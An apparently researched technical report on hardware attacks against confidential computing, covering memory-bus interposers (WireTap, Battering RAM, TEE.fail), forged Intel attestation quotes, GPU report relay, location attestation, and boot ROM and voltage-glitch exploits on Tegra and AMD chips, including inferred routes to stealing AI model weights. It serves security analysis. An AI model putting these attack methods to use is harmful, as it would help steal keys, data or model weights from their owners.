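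| Write | Data | Ciphertext, deterministic | Ciphertext, with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 7C | 15 |
| 2 | yes | E1 | 9A |
| 3 | yes | E1 | 42 |
| 4 | no | 7C | D0 |
| 5 | yes | E1 | 3B |

A watcher without the key learns nothing from the last column. From the deterministic column, the watcher can see that writes 2, 3 and 5 were identical, and knowing one of the five answers is enough to read them all. Intel (2026) calls this method "a codebook" in a technical paper on its memory protections. The codebook is useful only when a block has few possible values. A 16-byte block of random data has $2^{128}$, far too many to list.

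Intel knew about the limitation from the start. In a table by Johnson and colleagues, protection against hardware attacks on integrity, and against the replay of old data, changes from "yes" to "no". According to a note under the table, the new encryption protects secrets only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once. Linux developers discussed the loss in 2020, while adding SGX support to the kernel. In *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, Dr. Greg (2020) pointed out that an attacker would need an interposer on the memory bus.

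### How repeated ciphertext gives away a signing key

Intel's server attestation uses a signature scheme called ECDSA. The signer has a long-term private key $d$ and picks a fresh random number $k$ for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, where $r$ comes from multiplying a fixed point on an elliptic curve by $k$. With $h$ as the hash of the message and $n$ as a public constant,

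$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n.$$

Everything on the right of the second equation is public except $k$, so an attacker who learns the random number $k$ used in a single signature can compute the private key.

To multiply by a number as large as $k$ in fewer steps, software first calculates a small table of multiples, then works through $k$ a few bits at a time and looks up the entry for those bits. Suppose it handles two bits at a time, so that the table has four entries, which appear in encrypted form on the memory bus as 7C, E1, 3A and 90. A watcher who then sees 3A, 7C and 90 can conclude, without decrypting anything, that $k$ begins 10, 00, 11.

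Programmers have long written signing code to run in constant time, so that its duration and pattern of memory access don't depend on the secret. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this leak, because the information is in the ciphertext itself.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published two attacks that used interposers on DDR4, the older type of server memory. Both worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors.

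WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that only records traffic. The researchers matched ciphertexts from SGX's quoting enclave and recovered the machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes according to SecurityWeek. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they describe the victim as a machine "in fully trusted status". They then forged quotes and used them against two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, which encrypt their contract data. The networks' key-sharing software accepted the forgeries, and the researchers could decrypt contract data across each network. CyberLink's film service had released its keys in the same way, but it had chosen to accept a machine that was out of date, a warning sign that Phala and Secret did not have.

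Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer that redirects memory requests so that two addresses, called aliases, lead to the same physical location. Johnson and colleagues had warned that, because all enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key, a malicious enclave with an alias into another enclave's memory could get past the ownership checks. They also wrote that no hardware could detect such aliases while the machine was running. Firmware looks for them at boot instead.

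The Battering RAM device behaves normally at boot and later starts redirecting memory accesses "with just a flip of a switch", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). On AMD's current confidential VM feature, SEV-SNP, the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or replay an old copy of it. KU Leuven says the device costs under 50 euros. The same group published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Battering RAM evades the software fixes that Intel and AMD released in response. Jo Van Bulck, who also worked on Foreshadow, said the attacker needs only "limited physical access to a server's motherboard".

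### TEE.fail and the PCK

The WireTap researchers later attacked newer servers with DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on work first disclosed in October 2025, reports the first attack of this kind on DDR5 and the first extraction of an attestation key from a fully updated TDX system.

The researchers tested fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. They used the interposer to monitor the memory bus while the PCE signed, and recovered the PCK from one signing operation. They then created their own attestation keys, certified them with the stolen PCK and signed SGX and TDX quotes for unprotected software without using an Intel quoting enclave.

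The machine had Intel's best status, UpToDate, which means it had every security fix Intel had issued. The status doesn't show whether somebody has copied the PCK, and no fix exists for this attack. Refusing every machine with an out-of-date status would have protected CyberLink, but a verifier with that policy would have accepted the forged quotes.

The TEE.fail team built its equipment for attacking the memory bus from second-hand parts for under $1,000, within reach of a computer hobbyist. Operators could previously argue that such attacks required a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues trace a cost estimate of about $170,000 to the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. The attack in that paper, Membuster, learned which addresses an enclave used from the unencrypted address lines, and did not attack the encrypted data.

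Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as the device. A thief who briefly got into a server room might not control the kernel, but the server's operator already does and isn't limited to a brief visit.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
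| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | Third-generation Xeon Scalable (SGX) | Third-generation Xeon Scalable (SGX); AMD with SEV-SNP | Fifth-generation Xeon Scalable (SGX and TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) |
| Method | Passive: records ciphertext | Active: redirects memory addresses | Passive: records ciphertext |
| Reported cost or time | Key within 45 minutes | Device under 50 euros | Equipment under 1,000 dollars; three minutes by one description |
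| What the attacker obtained | The machine's SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel: the PCK. AMD: a signing key belonging to a program in the VM |
| State of the machine | Fully trusted | Had the boot-time check for aliases, which the device evaded | Intel: UpToDate |

The researchers tested the forged quotes on services in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX so that users don't have to trust whoever runs the machines. A malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The researchers also defeated Phala's dstack, a toolkit for running software containers under TDX, by pairing the forged CPU evidence with a genuine GPU report from a different computer.

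Chuang and colleagues attacked the Secret network without using the PCK. Every validating machine in that network holds the same master key inside an SGX enclave. The researchers watched the enclave use its private key to agree on a shared secret with another party, recovered that private key and used it to obtain the master key. They conclude that Intel would not solve the problem by protecting only the PCE and the quoting enclave, since an attacker can attack the application's secrets directly.

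### What TEE.fail showed on AMD

AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a confidential VM's encrypted memory. AMD introduced it after researchers used that access to match ciphertexts without any physical device. A device on the memory bus doesn't go through the host's software, so the feature doesn't stop it.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while its constant-time ECDSA code ran inside a confidential VM. A thief could use one of these keys to impersonate the program in the VM, such as a web server, but not to sign an AMD attestation report. A separate security processor on the same chip handles the key that signs those reports, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), and the team did not report extracting it.

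*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's older Zen 3 server processor. The attack first takes control of the security processor by exploiting a fault in how it decrypts firmware. It then exploits weak access control on the fuses to read the seed from which the chip derives its VCEK. AMD mixes the patch level into each VCEK so that a patched chip signs with a new key, but an attacker who has the seed can derive the key for any patch level. For Milan, this is worse than TEE.fail's result, and it doesn't need an interposer.

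### Physical attack and the vendors' threat model

Neither Intel nor AMD treats TEE.fail as a vulnerability to fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but says Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation for SEV-SNP.

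The vendors have a consistent case. They designed these features for data centres, where the cloud company guards the building and the customer wants protection from the company's software and administrators. Johnson and colleagues documented the limits in 2021, four years before anyone demonstrated the attack on a server. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on countermeasures, points out that an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself, which is harder in a closely guarded data centre.

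Chuang and colleagues don't dispute what the documents exclude, but they object that many products use the technology for a purpose that the exclusion rules out. Blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation, and tell users that the hardware removes the need to trust the operator. In those networks, the person with physical access is the adversary. An attestation report identifies the chip and its software, but not where the chip is or who has physical access to it.

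That criticism seems right to the extent that a buyer relies on attestation alone. Intel had published the limitation, so the criticism is more convincing when applied to the services that promised more than Intel did. Still, a status called UpToDate can lead a reader to assume that the machine can keep its keys.

### Fixes and recovery since the disclosure

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption engine of existing processors through microcode. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described the remedy as a change to the processor's hardware.

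Some Intel platforms offer a stronger mode called Cryptographic Integrity, which stores a short authentication code with each 64-byte line of memory. In the April 2026 revision of its technical paper, Intel rates both this mode and the ordinary one as only partly protecting secrets from physical attack. Neither prevents the replay of old data. The authentication code lets the processor detect some tampering, but not a passive interposer, which doesn't alter the data.

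The paper suggests a software remedy in which a programmer mixes random values into sensitive data before writing it to memory. Adding a random value once merely makes the dictionary bigger. Changing the value at every write protects the data better but takes extra storage. A developer could do this for the most sensitive parts of a program, such as its signing code, but would have to find every place where a secret leaves a recognisable pattern.

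After a patchable flaw, a TCB recovery replaces the keys of updated machines, but TEE.fail has no patch to trigger one. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a user called Elod asked on Intel's forum what an owner should do after a key leaks. Intel's set-up guide suggests a partial remedy, an SGX factory reset, after which the server must register again. The reset should produce new platform keys and so a new PCK, but the thief could keep using the old certificate until Intel revoked it. Verifiers might still accept that certificate for up to 30 days after revocation, because they may cache Intel's revocation lists for that long.

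### Weights in another party's building

Nobody has published an account of model weights being stolen by these methods, so what follows is inferred from the results on CPUs. TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system, and a company that runs a licensed model in its own building has both.

The company could attack in two ways. One is to extract the PCK from its own server, forge a TDX quote for an ordinary program and collect the model's key, adding a report from its own GPU if the key release service requires one. Unlike the old machine used to fool CyberLink, this server would pass even a strict check of its patch level.

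The other way is to recover a confidential VM's private key without attacking attestation. A genuine VM must use its newly generated private key to decrypt the message containing the model's key, an operation similar to the one the researchers observed in the Secret network's enclave. The host carries this message, so an attacker who recovered the private key could decrypt it too. This would be harder, because the VM generates a new key pair for each request and the attacker may get only one chance to observe the operation. Developers could also harden this step with the randomisation that Intel recommends, but they do not control the PCE's code.

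Model weights are a poor target for a ciphertext dictionary because 16-byte blocks of parameters rarely repeat predictably, but the much smaller keys are vulnerable.

On SEV-SNP, TEE.fail would allow the second kind of attack but not the first, because it didn't extract AMD's attestation key. The Milan result would allow the first kind on Milan servers, so a model's owner has reason to refuse them altogether.

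A list of enrolled processors gives little protection in this case, because the licensee's own server is on it. The owner of the weights would have to control access to the machine itself, for instance by keeping it in a locked cage under the owner's cameras, or choose a host with less reason to steal the model. In a large cloud provider's data centre, the remaining risk comes from employees with access to the hardware and anyone who handled the server before it was installed. The Hacker News lists the supply chain as one way to get an interposer into a machine.

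## Can one machine present another machine's GPU report?

An attacker with a copied PCK can forge the CPU report that a key release service requires. The service may also require a GPU report, but that report can come from a different computer. A valid GPU report proves that some genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware responded to the service's challenge, but not that the GPU is in the machine requesting the model's key.

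### Replay and relay

The random number in each challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, but not from relaying the challenge to another machine and submitting that machine's response as their own. The response contains the right number and has a valid signature. NVIDIA has no reason to revoke the GPU, since nobody has copied its keys.

The attacker doesn't have to own the other machine. For *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of Google Cloud, the security company CENSUS rented a confidential VM with an H100 and ran GPU attestation from software inside it. Other customers can do the same.

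The result of a successful check doesn't identify the host either. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result from Intel Trust Authority, its online verification service. For each GPU, the sample lists the chip's architecture, a unique device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, the status of the certificates and whether the random number matched, but nothing that identifies the computer containing the GPU. Intel's guide also allows the GPU to be in a remote server, provided that the GPU's driver runs on that server.

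Releasing keys only to enrolled GPUs would stop an attacker from getting a key with a report from a stranger's GPU. But a report from a licensee's own enrolled GPU would still pass, no matter which server had requested the key.

The verifier could also reject slow responses, because relaying a report adds a network trip. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, expect time limits to expose long relay paths. Short paths are harder to detect because normal response times vary so much. In measurements by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, producing a CPU report took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a local server. If GPU report times vary similarly, the delay from a trip to another server in the same building would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

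### The TEE.fail demonstration

Chuang and colleagues carried out a relay against Phala's dstack toolkit as part of TEE.fail. They forged a TDX quote with the stolen PCK, then presented it with an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if both came from the same machine.

Researchers tested two applications that rely on dstack. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code, and the other is a front end for a large language model. In both cases, the NVIDIA attestation passed even though the workload ran with no hardware protection. A person who uploaded data to the notebook service or typed a prompt into the front end would have had apparent proof that the CPU and GPU were protected, while the operator could read everything.

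The researchers exploited the assumption that a GPU report submitted with a CPU report describes a GPU in the same machine. They did not extract a key from a GPU or forge an NVIDIA signature.

Nobody took a frontier model's weights in this experiment, so applying the result to a key release service requires a small inference. A service that checks the two reports separately would receive the same kind of evidence as the dstack applications did. If the evidence passed, the attacker would receive a model's decryption key instead of a user's data. Developers can add their own checks, so the result doesn't show that any particular lab's service would fail.

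### Why an intact GPU doesn't protect the model's key

In the H100's two-boundary design, the model's key goes to the confidential VM, so an attacker who impersonates the VM by forging its report receives the key. They can then decrypt the weights on any computer, without loading them onto the GPU whose report they presented. The attack does not require compromising that GPU's keys.

An attacker with a copied PCK and a genuine H100 in the same server doesn't need relay. Relay removes the need for an H100 in that server, so an attacker with one enrolled GPU can make requests from elsewhere. Preventing relay would make the attack less convenient, but the attacker could still forge the CPU report.

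Relay would matter much less in the one-boundary design, where only the accelerator can use the model's decryption key. The service would encrypt that key with a public key whose private half never leaves the accelerator. An attacker who relayed the accelerator's report would receive a message that only that accelerator could decrypt.

According to CENSUS, the GPU's report also leaves out the driver that controls the GPU. Its measurements cover the firmware stored on the card, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. The driver negotiates the session keys with the GPU, so a malicious driver could interfere with them. A verifier therefore has to check the driver's integrity through the CPU's report, which an attacker with a copied PCK can forge.

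### Binding the GPU to the VM and the key request

A genuine confidential VM can check its own GPU and connect the result to a request. CENSUS built its own version of this because Intel's combined check did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tested it in April 2025. The server inside the VM generated a key pair and a certificate, and placed the certificate's hash in its TDX quote along with the client's random number. The client checked the quote, opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate. The server then attested its GPU, and used that connection to return the result and receive the workload.

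The client could therefore tell that the GPU result came from the VM described in the CPU report. It relied on the VM's software for everything else. The server chose the random number for the GPU check, so a dishonest server might have been able to reuse an earlier result. A key release service could use the same method, with the VM's report also containing the public key that the service uses to encrypt the model's key.

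The VM must also verify that its encrypted channel ends at the GPU that signed the report. Otherwise, a dishonest host could attach a device that forwards the attestation request to a real GPU, negotiates the session keys itself and receives the weights. This attack wouldn't require a copied PCK. NVIDIA's driver negotiates the keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol that lets a device sign its part of the exchange. If the signing key descends from the same device identity key as the one that signs the report, the substitute device can't complete the exchange.

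Binding is simpler inside a single processor. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for SGX in which two enclaves on one machine, signed with the same developer's key, derive the same secret from the processor. An enclave can detect evidence relayed from another machine because that machine's secret is different. An Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU share no such secret, so they must create one through a key exchange.

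#### Composite attestation

Intel Trust Authority offers a combined check that Intel calls composite attestation. Client software collects a TDX quote and up to eight GPU reports, then submits them together. Intel checks the quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and returns one signed token with both results. An operator can also run the GPU check locally.

Intel recommends this method over checking a GPU alone, because the GPU depends on the confidential VM for its protection. The token proves that the evidence from both chips passed, but it doesn't by itself prove that they are in the same machine, since the client collects each piece of evidence independently. The method also adds another service to rely on. While testing Intel's service, CENSUS found a bug that it described as non-malicious and reported to Intel. It advises clients to compare the token's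 contents with the original quote.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a standard format for such tokens on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), would have a service release secrets only after a verifier had established that all the components were bound together. One field records whether they are "provably bound to each other" as true, false or unknown. The field is optional, so a key release service would have to require it and reject any value other than true.

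Kostal's draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026) assumes that the hardware doesn't change after deployment, so the operator's software must block the addition of a new GPU. It also assumes that GPUs don't exchange confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, which would rule out many arrangements for running a large model across several GPUs. The July revision is still a working document and expires on 20 January 2027.

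#### Trusted device connections

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) moves the binding into hardware. It is an extension to PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Trusted firmware on the CPU side authenticates the GPU, locks its configuration and assigns it to one VM. The VM can then accept the GPU into its protected boundary, and the two can exchange data without the shared staging memory. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

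Gu and colleagues could not use TDISP on their H100 system. Blackwell supports it in principle, but the first stable B200 release does not. It is unclear whether any cloud provider offers TDISP for GPUs in production in late 2026.

| Method | What a successful check proves | What a copied PCK still allows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite attestation | The CPU and GPU evidence both passed | Forging the CPU report and adding a report from any genuine GPU | Available from Intel for H100 and B200, on customers' own hardware and some clouds |
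| VM checks its own GPU and ties the result to the key request | If the VM is genuine, approved software checked the GPU, and only that VM can open the model's key | Forging a report for an ordinary program that skips the GPU check and holds the private key | Possible with existing tools; CENSUS built a working version in 2025 |
| TDISP | If the CPU is genuine, this GPU has a protected connection to this VM | Forging a report of a protected connection that doesn't exist | Specified and partly supported; production use with GPUs unclear |

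The third column follows from the fact that a remote verifier can't observe the connection between the CPU and the GPU, so it depends on signed evidence from the CPU's side. These methods help against a dishonest host who doesn't have a copied key, such as a cloud administrator who swaps a device, but they don't reveal that somebody has copied the CPU's signing key.

Some operators add network checks. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a design for renting machines from owners the customer has no reason to trust. A key service checks the Intel and NVIDIA evidence and releases a disk key that only the requesting VM can decrypt. Later requests must come from the same IP address, and the VM must pass attestation again about every 72 minutes. The address rule makes it harder to move the encrypted disk to another machine, but an operator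 who controls the network could probably still route another machine's traffic through the approved address.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Since these checks can't detect a copied PCK, a model's owner may prefer to keep the weights on machines that attackers can't physically reach. Rezabek and colleagues, from the blockchain company Flashbots, the Technical University of Munich and Imperial College London, propose a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence of a machine's location to attestation.

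DCEA uses a second root of trust, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a security chip in the server that stores measurements of the software loaded at boot and signs them on request. The cloud provider issues the certificate for the TPM's identity key, so a valid TPM signature is evidence that the machine belongs to the provider.

Checking the TPM and CPU reports separately would leave the same gap as checking the CPU and GPU separately. An attacker could run the VM at home and forward the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack. On a bare-metal server, where the customer controls the host's operating system, DCEA prevents this attack in four steps.

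1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including a software TPM that will serve the VM. The hardware TPM stores the measurements.
2. The software TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match approved values. The hardware TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The VM places a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
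4. The verifier checks both signatures, the random number and the hash, then compares the boot measurements in the two reports.

If an attacker forwards the request to another server, a different key signs the response, and that key doesn't match the hash in the VM's quote. The measurements alone would not be enough to detect this, because two servers running identical software produce the same values. The provider's certificate identifies the specific machine.

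DCEA also works with an ordinary rented VM, but gives weaker assurance there. The provider controls both the software TPM and its certificate, so the customer has to rely on the provider to manage them correctly.

#### Threat model

Rezabek and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, can alter or replay any message and may have help from an insider with administrator access. They exclude physical tampering, compromise of the chipmaker's supply chain and hardware flaws unknown at deployment, and they assume that nobody can forge a hardware signature. Their mathematical proof that the protocol ties the VM to its physical platform depends on these assumptions.

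The assumption about signatures limits DCEA's value against TEE.fail. The protocol makes it harder to extract a key from a machine that the provider guards, but an attacker may already have a PCK from a server at home. The attacker could rent a genuine server from an approved provider, obtain a valid TPM response from it and forge a TDX quote with the matching hash. This attack is an inference from the protocol, and nobody has reported one. To prevent it, the verifier would also have to confirm that the CPU named in the PCK certificate is in the provider's data centre.

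Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement supplies evidence of that kind. As Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe it, each server generates an identifier on installation, and the cloud provider signs a token stating that the identifier is in its inventory. The server's hardware includes the identifier in its TDX quotes, and the verifier checks that it matches the one in the token. An attacker with a copied PCK might write a false identifier into a quote, but couldn't alter the certificate that Intel issued for the PCK. Matching the certificate against the inventory would therefore be safer than relying on the body of the quote.

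The endorsement doesn't cover the integrity of the hypervisor, which DCEA measures on bare-metal servers. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using the endorsement and DCEA together. Neither protocol, as described, includes the GPU, so the VM would still have to attest its GPU and connect the result to the key request.

#### Prototype and overhead

The DCEA prototype ran on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. Of the five cloud providers that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google fully supported both the rented-VM and bare-metal versions. AMD's SEV-SNP lacked the runtime measurement registers that the protocol needs.

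The timings come from 500 runs of each operation. The hardware TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce a signed report, and the software TPM took about 0.3. Comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds. The reported total of roughly 0.6 seconds matches the sum for the software TPM and the faster of the two TDX results, 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud. With the hardware TPM and the slower TDX result, 1.1 seconds on a local server, the total would be about 1.9 seconds. Either delay is minor for a key release service that runs the check once at start-up.

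The harder requirement is organisational, because the protocol needs a cloud provider willing to certify both that a TPM is genuine and that the provider physically protects the machine. DCEA remains a research prototype, but the broader idea is spreading. Chuang and colleagues write that, after they disclosed TEE.fail, several blockchain services began implementing location checks or lists of approved CPUs.

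#### Reliance on the provider

DCEA treats the data centre's owner as a neutral third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its customers' machines than it could gain. This argument is reasonable for a large cloud company as a whole, but weaker for a technician with access to the racks, who doesn't bear the company's losses, and for a provider whose government can compel its cooperation. The weights of a frontier model could also be worth far more than the data on a typical server.

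The provider's records can be wrong even if its management is honest. According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, a compromised or dishonest operator could let an approved machine leave the building with its identifier intact. The machine would still pass the ownership check until the token expired or the provider updated its inventory. Until then, someone could attach an interposer to it elsewhere.

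A company running a licensed model in its own building has no outside provider to certify the machine's location. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could certify it by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion-detector records. They compare this with Apple's programme for checking the hardware of its Private Cloud Compute servers. To protect model weights, the authority would have to be independent of the licensee, and its seals would have to withstand a customer with unlimited time alone with the server.

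## What follows when a chip's boot ROM is faulty?

Location checks and lists of enrolled chips restrict which machines can request a model's key. But they rely on each chip having started with the vendor's own firmware and kept its secrets, and both conditions depend on the boot ROM.

The boot ROM checks and measures the first replaceable firmware. It can also read the secrets in the chip's fuses, which it needs to decrypt firmware or derive keys. Before starting the next stage, it locks access to those secrets until the next restart. An attacker who takes control before then can run unsigned firmware, record false measurements and read the fuses. The chip's later checks can't catch this, because they run in firmware the attacker chose.

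The vendor can't correct a faulty boot ROM in a chip it has already sold. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that owners may have to retire and replace a device with such a chip.

### Fusée Gelée

Much of the published evidence comes from Tegra, NVIDIA's line of chips for tablets, games consoles and cars. Tegra chips have a different boot design from NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, so a flaw in a Tegra boot ROM is not evidence that the H100 has the same flaw.

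Tegra chips have a USB recovery mode, which lets a manufacturer install firmware on a device whose storage is empty or damaged. In this mode, the boot ROM carries out commands from a connected computer only if they have a valid signature. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Temkin (2018) reported a way around this check that she named Fusée Gelée.

The boot ROM stores incoming data in memory before it checks the signature, and meanwhile it answers routine USB queries from the connected computer. Each query includes the maximum number of bytes the computer will accept. The chip should send its full answer or that many bytes, whichever is shorter. For a few types of query, the code used the computer's maximum without comparing it with the length of the actual answer, so a reply that should have been two bytes long could be tens of thousands. Copying that much data overflowed a small buffer and overwrote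 the memory in which the processor records what to run next. The processor then ran the attacker's unsigned code, which was already in memory.

The signature check was sound, but the attack took control before the boot ROM reached it. Temkin also found that the boot ROM had none of the usual defences against overflows, which she thought the designers had omitted to keep it small and simple.

None of the lock-outs had taken effect yet, so the attacker's code could read the fuses and the keys stored in them. Temkin's demonstration program displayed fuse data and protected boot ROM contents on the screen of a Nintendo Switch, a games console that uses the Tegra X1. She believed that the flaw affected every Tegra chip released before the X2. *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the affected products as some Tegra processors released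 before 2016 and says that the attacker needs physical access to the USB port.

Several groups found the flaw independently. According to *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, the console hacking group fail0verflow had given Google 90 days' notice because Android devices often use Tegra chips. The deadline was 25 April 2018, but somebody else published the flaw two days earlier. Temkin had planned to publish on 15 June, or sooner if another group released it first. She knew of a group that said it would sell access to such an exploit.

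Temkin could offer no repair for devices already sold. NVIDIA can correct small errors in a Tegra boot ROM by writing patches into spare fuses, but manufacturers blow another fuse before sale that prevents this. According to MITRE, the fix reached only newly manufactured consoles. fail0verflow adds that existing software can't detect the exploit because it leaves the device's storage untouched, although the attacker must repeat it at every start.

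### Voltage faults on the Tegra X2

A boot ROM can also fail without a programming error. A chip calculates correctly only while its voltage, clock and temperature stay within set limits. If the voltage drops for a fraction of a second, the processor may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. If it skips the instruction that acts on a failed check, it carries on as though the check had passed. Deliberately causing such errors is called fault injection, or voltage glitching when the attacker disturbs the power supply. Smartcard makers began defending against it around 2000.

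*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, a chip found in Tesla's driver-assistance computers and Mercedes infotainment systems. The X2's boot ROM contains a second loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. This loader accepts code over a serial connection and runs it with the highest privileges, without checking a signature. The boot ROM starts it only if the chip's fuses identify a test or pre-production part. The researchers disturbed the power while the boot ROM checked those fuses, which made it start the test loader on an ordinary chip. Finding the right moment took about eight hours, after which the attack usually worked within two seconds.

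The researchers read the whole boot ROM and the keys held in fuses and registers. They used these to decrypt the next boot stage, which NVIDIA distributes encrypted and signed. They write that an attacker could then decrypt the device maker's own software. Of these results, this is the closest to the theft of an encrypted model, because a company had stored its encrypted software beside a chip that held the key. The comparison is an inference, because the study did not involve model weights.

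NVIDIA reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affected the X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering the sensitive parts of the circuit board with resistant epoxy or fixed metal shielding. The researchers replied that an attacker targeting a single device could move the chip to their own board.

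Katze took the work further at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025. She had begun with the Magic Leap One, a headset built on the X2, because its maker was shutting down the servers that owners needed to activate it. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes how she used fault injection to copy the boot ROM from an X2 development kit, then found a vulnerability in its USB recovery mode. The flaw affects every X2, allows code to run at the highest privilege level and can't be patched. Katze showed that the exploit also works on Tesla's Autopilot hardware.

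She doesn't mention device keys in her summary of the talk, but the 2021 team had read the X2's keys from the same privilege level. According to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), the X2 is no longer in production and later chips have fixes for the most serious flaws.

The same thing had happened to the Tegra X1. Researchers used voltage faults to copy its boot ROM, studied the code and found a bug they could exploit without any faults. On both Tegra chips, fault injection gave researchers the code in which they found a flaw common to every chip of that model, which is a reason for vendors not to dismiss it as a slow laboratory attack on one chip at a time.

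### AMD's secure processor

The AMD Secure Processor signs AMD's attestation reports and manages the memory keys of confidential VMs. Its boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and checks the key against a hash stored in the ROM. If the key matches, the ROM uses it to check the firmware.

Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, lowered the voltage during that comparison, which made the boot ROM accept their own key. They could then sign any firmware for the secure processor. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 EPYC server processors, every generation that supported SEV at the time. It used a microcontroller costing about $30 and a flash programmer costing about $12. With tuned settings, the average time to succeed ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Boot code suits this kind of attack because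 an attacker can simply restart the chip and try again after a failure.

On a Zen 2 system, the researchers used their access to install modified firmware that didn't enforce the VM owner's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt the VM's memory with AMD's debugging commands. The modification doesn't change the VM's measurement, so the owner's attestation check still succeeds.

The researchers also extracted the endorsement keys that the secure processor uses to sign attestation reports. As proof, they used the keys to sign the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone can verify with public keys from AMD's servers.

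#### Why new firmware didn't restore trust

In the first versions of SEV, each processor had one fixed endorsement key that AMD couldn't revoke. SEV-SNP replaced it with the VCEK, which changes with the security version of the firmware. Buhren and colleagues reconstructed how the processor derives it. In simplified form, for a single firmware component with version number $v$ between 0 and 255,

$$s_v = H^{255-v}(s_{255})$$

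where $s_{255}$ is a secret derived from the fuses, $H$ is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the processor applies it. At version 10 it hashes the secret 245 times. One more hash gives the secret for version 9, but nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards to version 11. A thief who steals the version 10 secret can therefore imitate older firmware but not a later, patched version. The real scheme repeats the process for several components, and the VCEK comes from the final result.

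The boot ROM reads the version number from the firmware it is about to start. Once the researchers could make it accept their own firmware, they labelled that firmware with the highest version and received secrets from the top of the chain. From these they computed the VCEK of their Zen 3 processor for every possible combination of versions. No update can restore trust in a chip compromised this way, because the attacker can already compute its key for any later version. The software attack on Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server chip, later obtained the same kind of secret without fault injection.

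Buhren and colleagues proposed mixing a hash of the firmware into the key instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive its own key, which no verifier would accept. However, every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key, and a processor could no longer produce the keys for older versions.

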